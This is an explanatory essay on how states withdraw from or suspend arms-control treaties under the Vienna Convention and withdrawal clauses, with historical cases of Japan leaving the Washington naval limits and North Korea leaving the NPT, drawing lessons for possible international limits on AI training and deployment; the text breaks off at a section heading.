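# How states leave arms-control treaties when circumstances change, and what this means for limits on AI

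## How international law lets a state leave a treaty

An arms-control treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on the weapons they may build, test, keep or use. A government that once wanted the limits may later want to leave because a rival has grown stronger, a war has begun, technology has changed or another party has cheated. Japan, for example, left the naval limits of the interwar years. The United States, Russia and North Korea have left or suspended nuclear agreements, and several European states have recently left the ban on landmines. People who now propose limits on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem, and a numerical limit chosen this year may no longer make sense the next.

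International law starts from the maxim *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under the general law, a dissatisfied state must obey a treaty or renegotiate it with its partners. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that this fits awkwardly with most modern treaties, which include a clause letting a state leave without the others' permission.

It helps to keep five things apart:

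- Withdrawal, which lawyers also call denunciation, is a party's own act that ends its obligations. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which had limited missile defences.
- Suspension means that a state stops performing a treaty for a time but formally remains a party. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.
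- Expiry comes on a date that the text sets. New START had a term of ten years, which the parties could extend by no more than five.
- Agreed amendment changes the terms by consent. States joining the European Union in the 2000s amended their investment treaties with the United States to remove clauses that clashed with EU law.
- Plain violation is conduct that breaks a treaty still in force. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in breach of a 1977 treaty with Hungary.

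The most important distinction is between withdrawing from a treaty and violating it. A state that has properly withdrawn may openly do what the treaty prohibited, while a state that violates the treaty is still bound by it. Helfer argued that the two also face different risks of sanctions and different damage to their reputations. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, but a treaty among many states normally stays in force for those that remain.

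### The Vienna Convention, article by article

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules (FCDO, 1980). Its list of ways to leave a treaty is meant to be complete, so a state may leave only under the treaty's own terms or on one of the Convention's grounds.

In the ordinary case, Article 54 lets a party leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Negotiators can make the exit conditions as loose or as strict as they like, but a state that joins accepts them. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that if a state tries to leave without following these conditions, the attempt has no effect. The state is still a party, and it may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

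Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. The rule was a compromise, reached after two British lawyers who reported in turn to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, disagreed about how to treat such treaties. In 1957, Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that states could not leave them, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963, Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type, and he listed disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The Commission could not agree on his categories, so it relied instead on the treaty's "nature" and the parties' intention. Lawyers still argue over what those terms mean.

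The presumption has some force in practice. In 1997 North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee answered that the omission was deliberate, because the drafters had put an exit clause into a protocol to the same treaty. The UN Secretary-General also took the view that North Korea could not withdraw, because Article 54 required the consent of every other party. Denmark refused its consent in writing. North Korea seems to have given way, since it filed its overdue report under the treaty in 2000.

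The rules for suspending a treaty are narrower than those for leaving it. Under Article 57 a state may suspend a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or with the consent of all the parties. Article 58 also lets some parties to a multilateral treaty suspend it among themselves, if this does not affect the others' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. Many treaties with a withdrawal clause have no suspension clause, so a government that wants to pause alone has to rely on one of the Convention's special grounds, chiefly another party's breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. Under Article 44 a right to withdraw or suspend applies to the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a state normally cannot drop only the clauses it dislikes. During a suspension, Article 72 requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Building the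 forces that an arms treaty had capped would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

Article 60 deals with material breach. The term covers a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, and the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. What the injured side may do depends on how many parties there are:

- In a two-party treaty, the other party may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part.
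- In a treaty among many states, all the others acting unanimously may suspend or terminate it, either towards the offender or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance altogether, if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes the position of every party.

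A disarmament treaty is the natural example of that last kind, since one state's secret arsenal threatens all the others. But a state acting alone can only suspend the treaty. To terminate a multilateral treaty for breach, all the innocent parties must agree. Under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach or a changed circumstance and then behaves as though the treaty were still in operation can lose the right to rely on it.

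Article 62 covers fundamental change of circumstances, a long-standing doctrine known as *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing as they do"). Its drafters worded it as a prohibition with exceptions, so a state may not invoke a change unless it meets every one of several conditions. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot invoke Article 62 at all if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. If the conditions are met and neither exclusion applies, the state may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it.

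Under Article 65, a state relying on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties of its proposed action and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either side can request a five-member conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Under Article 70, termination frees the parties from performing the treaty further but does not affect rights and obligations already created by its performance. Helfer reads these rules together as a deterrent, because a state remains bound during the notice period and responsible after it leaves for any breach in that time, so it cannot use withdrawal to escape responsibility for an earlier violation.

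### Hungary, the Danube and the limits of Article 62

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) shows most clearly how strictly judges apply these grounds. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build two sets of locks with hydroelectric plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian, as a single joint investment. The project became deeply unpopular in Hungary, and in 1989 its government suspended and then abandoned the Nagymaros works. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its own part, and in November 1991 it began work on a substitute, Variant C, that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated with effect from 25 May, and that October Czechoslovakia dammed the river.

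The treaty had no exit clause, and the Court saw no sign that the parties had meant to allow one, so Hungary needed one of the Vienna Convention's grounds. (The Convention did not apply directly, because both states had ratified it only after 1977. The Court treated Articles 60 to 62 as in many respects a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that applies to states generally, which is why the case matters beyond the Convention's own parties.)

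The Court rejected Hungary's plea of changed circumstances, though the plea looks strong. Between 1977 and 1992 the political and economic systems of both countries had changed profoundly, the project had become less profitable, knowledge of its environmental effects had advanced, and environmental law had developed. The judges accepted that political conditions had been relevant to the treaty, but found that they were not tied closely enough to its purposes of energy, flood control and navigation to be an essential basis of consent. Any fall in profits was too small to transform the parties' obligations. The new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty contained articles through which the parties could have adapted the project to it. The Court found the changes insufficient, whether taken singly or together, and added that such a plea should succeed "only in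 exceptional cases".

The Court also rejected Hungary's other arguments. It held that a state of necessity may excuse a state from performing a treaty but does not end the treaty, and the duty to perform returns when the necessity passes. Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia's breach justified termination, but the Court found that Hungary had acted too early. Building Variant C was lawful, and Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992. Hungary had given notice of termination five months before that, to take effect after six days. Even with better timing, Hungary could not have relied on the breach, because its own earlier wrongdoing had led to Variant C. The Court also refused to accept that a treaty ends when both sides have broken it. By eleven votes to four, it found that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty, and it told the two governments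 to negotiate.

An arms treaty might fit Article 62 better than a dam treaty does, since the balance of forces between the parties is plausibly the basis on which they agreed. But a rival's growth or a new weapon is among the most foreseeable changes, and if the treaty already has a clause for extraordinary events, it is hard to argue that nobody expected any. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is valid and usable in practice. Russia has nonetheless relied on it to suspend treaty limits.

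### The supreme-interests clause

Most modern arms-control treaties let a state leave without this difficulty because they contain a withdrawal clause. Its wording dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty's text, reproduced in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1963), allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter ..." its supreme interest. Versions of this clause appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the ABM Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the START treaty of 1991 and the conventions on chemical weapons and nuclear testing from the 1990s.

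The clause has several working parts, and negotiators have adjusted some of them over the years.

The departing state decides whether to leave, in the words of the clause, "in exercising its national sovereignty", and no court, council or majority of the parties has to agree. Its domestic law determines who in the government makes that decision, but often does so poorly. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, reports that only 43 of 190 written constitutions have any provision on leaving treaties. Nearly all of those 43 require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. In countries without such a provision, the executive has mostly acted alone. The other parties need not check whether the decision followed domestic law, because a notice from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister is valid internationally even when it violates that state's constitution.

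The clause does not define an extraordinary event. It plainly covers a rival's new weapon or a violation by another party. It may also cover events that no other state caused, such as the ageing of a state's own weapons. In August 1995 President Clinton said that if his advisers could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to the American deterrent, he would be prepared to use the clause in the proposed ban on all nuclear tests and resume testing.

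The event must relate to the treaty's subject matter, which is the most objective of the requirements. A dispute over tariffs, however bitter, would not justify leaving a test ban. But "related to" is a loose term, and a government with a real military grievance will rarely have trouble finding a connection.

The 1963 clause did not require a withdrawing state to give reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added that requirement. A withdrawing state must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, and its notice must name the events it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty and the 1996 test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, kept the duty to name the events. Most treaties outside arms control let a state leave without giving reasons, and Helfer finds that the few requirements to give them are easy to satisfy.

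The 1963 test-ban treaty set the notice period for withdrawal at three months, and the ABM and 1996 test-ban treaties set it at six. During that period the limits remain in force, and the other parties can argue against the withdrawal, offer concessions or begin their own preparations. Under the convention banning landmines, a withdrawal by a party at war cannot take effect until the fighting ends.

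### Who judges the judge?

Lawyers who call the withdrawal clause self-judging think the departing state cannot decide wrongly, or at least not in a way that other states can act on. Their best argument is the text. The condition for withdrawal is that the party "decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and the ABM Treaty required a statement only of the events that the party "regards" as the cause. The drafters could have set an objective test by writing "if extraordinary events have jeopardized", but they did not, presumably because no government would let its rival, or a panel of judges, rule on what threatens its survival. Helfer describes the general position similarly, with the departing state determining whether the facts justify its exit.

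The argument for limiting the right to withdraw rests on good faith. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, relies on Professor Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must do so honestly. In his view, the parties cannot have meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda* and give every state an unlimited right to free itself. The clause's wording also supports him. If any decision were enough, the words "extraordinary", "supreme" and "related to the subject matter" would be unnecessary, and the negotiators could have allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, as many other treaties do.

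The two camps differ less than they seem to, since Schwelb also leaves the decision with the state. They disagree about what happens when a state withdraws on a pretext. If good faith is a legal condition, the withdrawal has no effect and the state remains a party in breach, whereas if the clause is fully self-judging, the state is no longer a party. The good-faith reading seems to fit the wording better, but it has had little effect on how states behave. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. He found neither government's stated reasons persuasive, and saw no sign that having to give reasons had restrained either of them. In his judgment, neither suffered any negative consequences, and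 he feared this would make it easier for the next state to withdraw. He added that both had used a provision the other parties had agreed to, so withdrawing did not in itself break the rule that agreements must be kept.

### Why negotiators write exits into treaties

Helfer explains exit clauses as a form of insurance that states include even if it weakens the promise. When governments negotiate a treaty, they are uncertain about what other states really want, how those states will behave, and what shocks will come. A state that can leave a bad bargain risks less by joining, so more states join, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would if they couldn't leave. The clause also gives a state that can no longer live with a limit an alternative to staying in and cheating. This is a considerable benefit in an arms treaty, because an announced withdrawal, unlike a hidden violation,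 warns the other parties.

Easy exit can cause problems later, because a government may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Its partners know this from the start, so even those that want to cooperate invest less in a treaty that might not last. States can also use the threat of exit to bargain. The United States did this with the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrawing its funding when it left and rejoining after the organizations changed course. Negotiators therefore try to make exit easy enough that hesitant states sign, but hard enough that they do not leave on a whim.

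One tool for this is the length of the notice period. Peacock and colleagues (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, take up an argument from Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, that a relatively long notice period reduces the temptation to free-ride, or enjoy other states' restraint while dodging one's own. Other tools control when an exit can begin or take full effect. Huikuri (2023) compares three cases: a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time; the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves; and a party to the Paris Agreement on climate change could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another twelve months. So when President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the exit could not take effect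 until November 2020.

Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and found that 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human-rights treaties almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. One might expect the opposite, given how closely governments guard their defence. Many security agreements therefore fall under Article 56, with its presumption against leaving. Most treaties in the sample had only two parties, however, so the results are a poor guide to the large arms-control conventions. The overall share also depends on the sample, as an older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent.

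Some treaties let a state withdraw at any time, some forbid it for an initial period, and some allow it only at fixed intervals or after a particular event. In a few, joining a newer treaty automatically takes a state out of the older one. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. Huysmans and Crombez cite a later study by Koremenos in which more than half the sampled treaties departed from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months, which suggests that negotiators choose the period deliberately. Negotiators also often limit how long a treaty lasts. In another random sample, this one of 146 treaties, two-thirds had a finite duration.

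States use these exits less than their frequency in treaties might suggest, but more than lawyers long assumed. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any party, with an average of about eight withdrawals each. The count excludes two-party treaties, and so most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. States have used the supreme-interests clause even more rarely. Ahlström treats the American and North Korean exits as without precedent in modern arms control, which means that no state completed a withdrawal under the clause for almost forty years after the 1963 test ban, although successive treaties included it.

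### The limits at issue for AI

Proposals to limit AI mostly concern two stages, training and deployment. In training, a developer makes a model by having computers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of data. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training compute threshold here means a cap on that total. In deployment, the developer uses the finished model or lets others use it, and restrictions may forbid release or limit the model to certain users or tasks. States could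 write either kind of limit into a binding treaty, and the rules above would then apply: the exit clause if there is one, Article 56 if there is not, and the Vienna Convention's grounds of breach and changed circumstances. They could also make a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding, and companies can make non-binding promises too. The Vienna Convention does not govern such promises. Whoever made one can drop it without notice or reasons, unless the promise itself requires them. Other parties can respond with criticism or by dropping their own promises, but they cannot claim the legal remedies for breach of a treaty.

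## Japan leaves the naval limits, 1934–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty is forty years older than the supreme-interests clause and was easier to leave. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922 to stop a race in battleships. Any of them could end the treaty at the end of a fixed term or later by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest date allowed.

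### What the treaty capped

The text, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), deals mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, lighter-armoured battlecruisers. It set these limits:

- Total capital-ship tonnage could not exceed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures give the ratio of 5:5:3.
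- No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The figure is "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel.
- No capital ship could carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre.
- With a few listed exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921, and after that only to replace an old one.

The five powers also had to destroy ships. The scrapping tables list thirteen unfinished American capital ships and six Japanese ones, plus eight more that Japan had planned but not begun. Each navy could convert two of the ships it had to scrap into aircraft carriers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the number of cruisers, and the navies competed in cruisers instead.

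Japan accepted the ratio only in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands, which became Article XIX. Its strategists doubted that a fleet 60 per cent as large as the American one could win the battle that both navies expected in the western Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy minister, Admiral Tomosaburō Katō, therefore demanded the freeze. An American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, which made the ratio more tolerable.

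### A fixed term, then two years' notice

Under Article XXIII the treaty ran until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Giving notice a month too late for the 1936 date would have delayed the end by only about a month. All the parties had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

During the treaty's term, a party that believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference under Article XXI, but the conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting stopped. Neither article let a dissatisfied state leave in peacetime, so it could not lawfully leave before the end of 1936 without the others' consent.

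The treaty came into force on 17 August 1923 and lasted a little over thirteen years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites it as a precedent for AI but mistakenly says Japan gave notice after 24 years.

### What changed for Japan

Part of the Japanese navy had never accepted the bargain. Vice Admiral Kanji Katō wanted at least 70 per cent, and when Japan agreed to 60, he swore that war with America had started that day. Tomosaburō Katō, who had negotiated the treaty and led the faction that supported it, died in 1923, and the navy's leaders fought over the ratio for the rest of the decade.

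The quarrel reached a crisis over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the ratios to cruisers and other smaller warships. Japan obtained 69.75 per cent of American strength in these ships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the type the admirals cared about most. As a concession, the Americans agreed not to finish their last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan's ratio would be 72.2 per cent in 1935 and fall after that. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and he needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Kanji Katō had lost the vote, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, he then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

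Japan's position abroad changed as well. Its army invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 the government announced it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned the invasion.

American building probably mattered too. The five-to-three ratio put Japan at little disadvantage while the United States left its quota unfilled, as it did in the 1920s, when Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded two. In 1934 President Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, to bring the fleet up to the treaty limits. This was lawful, but it meant that the United States would actually have the lead in ships that the treaties allowed. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said that American building to treaty limits was causing uneasiness in Japan, according to *Naval Policy*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's digital archive Papers Past.

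### The notice of December 1934

Japan gave plenty of warning. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reported that early in 1934 Foreign Minister Hirota told the Japanese parliament he doubted whether limiting navies by ratio was rational. When preliminary talks opened in London that October, the Japanese delegation asked for a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for all the major navies. In November the Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, announced in a speech in Philadelphia that his government would terminate the treaty. The Privy Council, which advised the Emperor, passed its resolution on the notice of termination on 19 December. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) described great rejoicing at the news, which senior officers radioed to every squadron and base.

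Saito delivered the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German survey of recent treaties, reprints the text. The notice cites Article XXIII, states the intention to terminate and gives the date the treaty will end, but it includes no reason.

Japan explained its decision in a separate note, which it was not obliged to send. Saito told the Americans in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels", and so could not let the treaty continue. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused. Saito added that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy. He did not accuse anyone of cheating or cite any extraordinary event.

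The United States did not dispute Japan's right to leave. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. He expressed regret, but stressed that the limits would stay in force for two more years, during which the powers could negotiate. He rejected the principle of equal armaments because countries have different defensive needs, and offered "equality of security" instead. Davis, the head of the American delegation, privately advised against punishing Japan for "something she has a legal right to do" in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. In his view, Japan had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty, a separate 1922 agreement about China.

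### The London conference fails

The powers met in London in December 1935, within the one-year limit set by Article XXIII. Japan again proposed a common upper limit. Davis later told the Senate (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936) that this meant replacing the 5-5-3 ratio with 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. He said equal fleets would give Japan superiority because the other powers had more to defend. The Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936.

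Davis also testified that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States, not just Japan, refused to continue the existing ratios. France had never liked them, and declared when it ratified the treaty in 1923 that they did not reflect the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests. The U.S. Naval Institute also blames Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, for not committing their prestige to the talks as their predecessors had in 1930. Both governments thought they would win an arms race if one came.

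The Washington limits and those of the 1930 London treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Because the Washington treaty ended for every party, Japan also lost the freeze on American bases in the Pacific.

### A limit that could rise without anyone leaving

On 25 March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a looser treaty. The text, transcribed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size and guns of each type of ship and required each party to tell the others about each new ship at least four months before laying its keel. It no longer set a ratio or capped total tonnage. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942 and had no withdrawal clause. Davis told the senators that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because of its rigidity, and he hoped that a more flexible one would last longer.

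The flexibility came from relaxation conditions, which the parties agreed would loosen a limit for all of them once met. The simplest concerned battleship guns, which could be no larger than 14 inches. If any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept that limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would go back to 16 inches, and no one had to give notice or argue a case. Britain pressed Japan to accept the 14-inch limit, but Japan refused, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

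Article 25, which diplomats called the escalator clause, applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. Each party could then exceed them too, but only as far as it considered necessary for its national security. It first had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties then consulted to try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each was free to go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

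The trigger was deliberately narrow. Under Article 26, a party that cited any other change of circumstances could depart only from the building programme it had announced for that year, and the limits on size and guns still applied. It also could not count another party's building within the limits as a change of circumstances, so an American programme like that of 1934 would not have given any party grounds to depart.

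### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

By early 1938, Japan was rumoured to be building battleships far above 35,000 tons. Members of the British Parliament mentioned 43,000 tons in questions recorded in Hansard (1938), and Time magazine reported 46,000. On 5 February, Britain, the United States and France asked Tokyo for information and for an assurance that it would keep to the limits. The British wanted an answer by 20 February, according to Papers Past's *Text of Notes*.

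On 12 February Japan declined to give the information or the assurances, and it would not discuss limits on tonnage per ship or on guns, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons. Japan's defence, according to press reports of the reply, was that it had not signed the treaty it was suspected of breaking and was still willing to discuss limits on the total size of fleets.

The three powers now turned to Article 25. They had no proof of what Japan was building, and the treaty gave them no means of getting any, so they acted on rumour and on Japan's refusal to deny it. They also disagreed about the new tonnage limit. According to a summary of American cables posted by The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents, British Admiralty officials asked in March for about 42,000 tons, enough for a ship with nine 16-inch guns. After three months of talks, the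 parties signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure all could agree on. He said Britain would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped the other European navies would do the same.

The clause succeeded in relaxing a limit without losing the treaty. No party left, Germany signed a parallel protocol with Britain on the same day, and Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, acceded to the protocol in December. But the parties had based the new ceiling on a guess that was far too low.

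### What the navies built

*Yamato*, the first of the ships behind the rumours, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japanese designers had begun work on her in late 1934, around the time of the notice, and the navy kept her size secret. The design work did not violate the Washington treaty, which prohibited acquiring or building an oversized ship but not designing one. The yard at Kure laid her keel in November 1937, when Japan was no longer bound by any naval limits.

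Britain prepared during the notice period too. In January 1936 it approved a schedule for ten new battleships by 1940–41, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board. It laid down the first two, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits expired. Britain had ordered them early, so it built both with 14-inch guns, the new treaty's limit. The United States started *North Carolina* that October and could still change her design to 16-inch guns after Japan refused the 14-inch limit. Britain's restraint therefore left it with smaller guns than the United States or Japan. The Americans later designed the *Iowa* class at 45,000 tons, the full 1938 allowance. War in September 1939 ended what was left of the system, and Britain gave up the 1936 limits that month.

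### How much restraint did the treaty buy?

The case for the treaty is strong on battleships. The powers scrapped ships as the treaty's tables required and cut their naval budgets, and the three largest navies began almost no battleships between 1922 and 1937. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, present-day historians generally agree that the system reduced defence spending and promoted international harmony. The limits also held for almost fifteen years even though Kanji Katō's faction opposed the ratio from the start.

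Sceptics say the treaty recorded what governments already wanted. In the 1920s governments were short of money, and their economists believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, said that reason and each country's economic circumstances were the real limits on navies. By the mid-1930s governments had found that building warships could revive an economy. Once the Japanese cabinet sided with its admirals, nothing in the treaty could keep Japan in it.

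The sceptics are probably right about why the limits ended, but that doesn't mean the treaty did nothing while it lasted. Without a treaty to defend, Hamaguchi would have had a much weaker case against his admirals in 1930. The effect of the fixed term is harder to judge, because Japan, the only government that decided to leave, did so just as the first deadline arrived, and nobody knows whether it would have left sooner if the treaty had allowed it.

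The two-year notice period is more likely to have restrained Japan. Japan left the naval treaty by the prescribed procedure and laid down no battleship until the two years were over. It had already broken the Nine-Power Treaty in Manchuria, so a general respect for treaties does not explain this restraint. The other powers knew when the limits would end and had time to plan, though they did not learn the size of the ship Japan was designing.

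## North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993–2003

Japan gave full notice before leaving the naval limits. North Korea gave the other parties only one day's notice when it announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in January 2003, although the treaty required three months. It claimed that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Governments have never settled whether the withdrawal was lawful or whether North Korea is still a party.

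### The bargain and its exit clause

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful use. They also accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it.

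Article X of the treaty contains the supreme-interests clause and requires three months' notice. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, trace the clause's wording to the test-ban talks of 1963. Britain and the United States entered those talks with a draft that listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty. The draft also let a state that wanted to leave call a conference of the parties to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right to leave and did not want any wording that China might take as a reference to itself, so the two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events".

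In 1968 Brazil objected to the NPT's added requirement that a departing state notify the UN Security Council and give its reasons, because it thought the Council should have no role in treaty withdrawal. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace, and the Soviet delegate added that it should hear the reasons from the departing state itself. Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the Council may judge whether those reasons are adequate. They may be right, but Article X does not require the Council's approval. To stop a withdrawal, the Council has to use its powers under the UN Charter, and any of its five permanent members can veto the attempt.

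### The inspection dispute

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. Its state news agency later said the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear power plants (KCNA, 2003). The treaty allowed eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years and blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The United States removed those weapons in 1991 and called off Team Spirit, its annual military exercise with South Korea, in January 1992. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement that month.

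Inspections began in May 1992 and soon cast doubt on North Korea's declaration that it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium that North Korea presented matched neither the history of the fuel it had supposedly come from nor the waste from the separation. North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared, and the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

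The agency asked to take samples at two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them, a building under military control, and later learned that it had an underground level they had not seen. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was using information from another country. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access under the rules for special inspections. The agency's Board of Governors declared access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. The safeguards agreement required North Korea to act on this finding without delay, even while it disputed the request.

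On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. Its statement, which the IAEA reprinted in full, gives two main reasons:

- The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, which North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war.
- IAEA officials had given up their impartiality by demanding, on the strength of American intelligence, to inspect military bases. North Korea regarded the United States as an enemy in an unfinished war, and expected that if it opened one base, the Americans would demand another.

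North Korea also said that it had joined the treaty to remove the American nuclear threat, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had ignored its demand for an inspection of American bases in South Korea.

Blix replied the same day that the treaty and the safeguards agreement remained in force for three months. North Korea still refused to admit the inspectors. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records), issued a joint statement that day. They questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events relating to the treaty's subject and urged it to retract its notice, but did not call the notice invalid (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*).

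### A notice suspended for ten years

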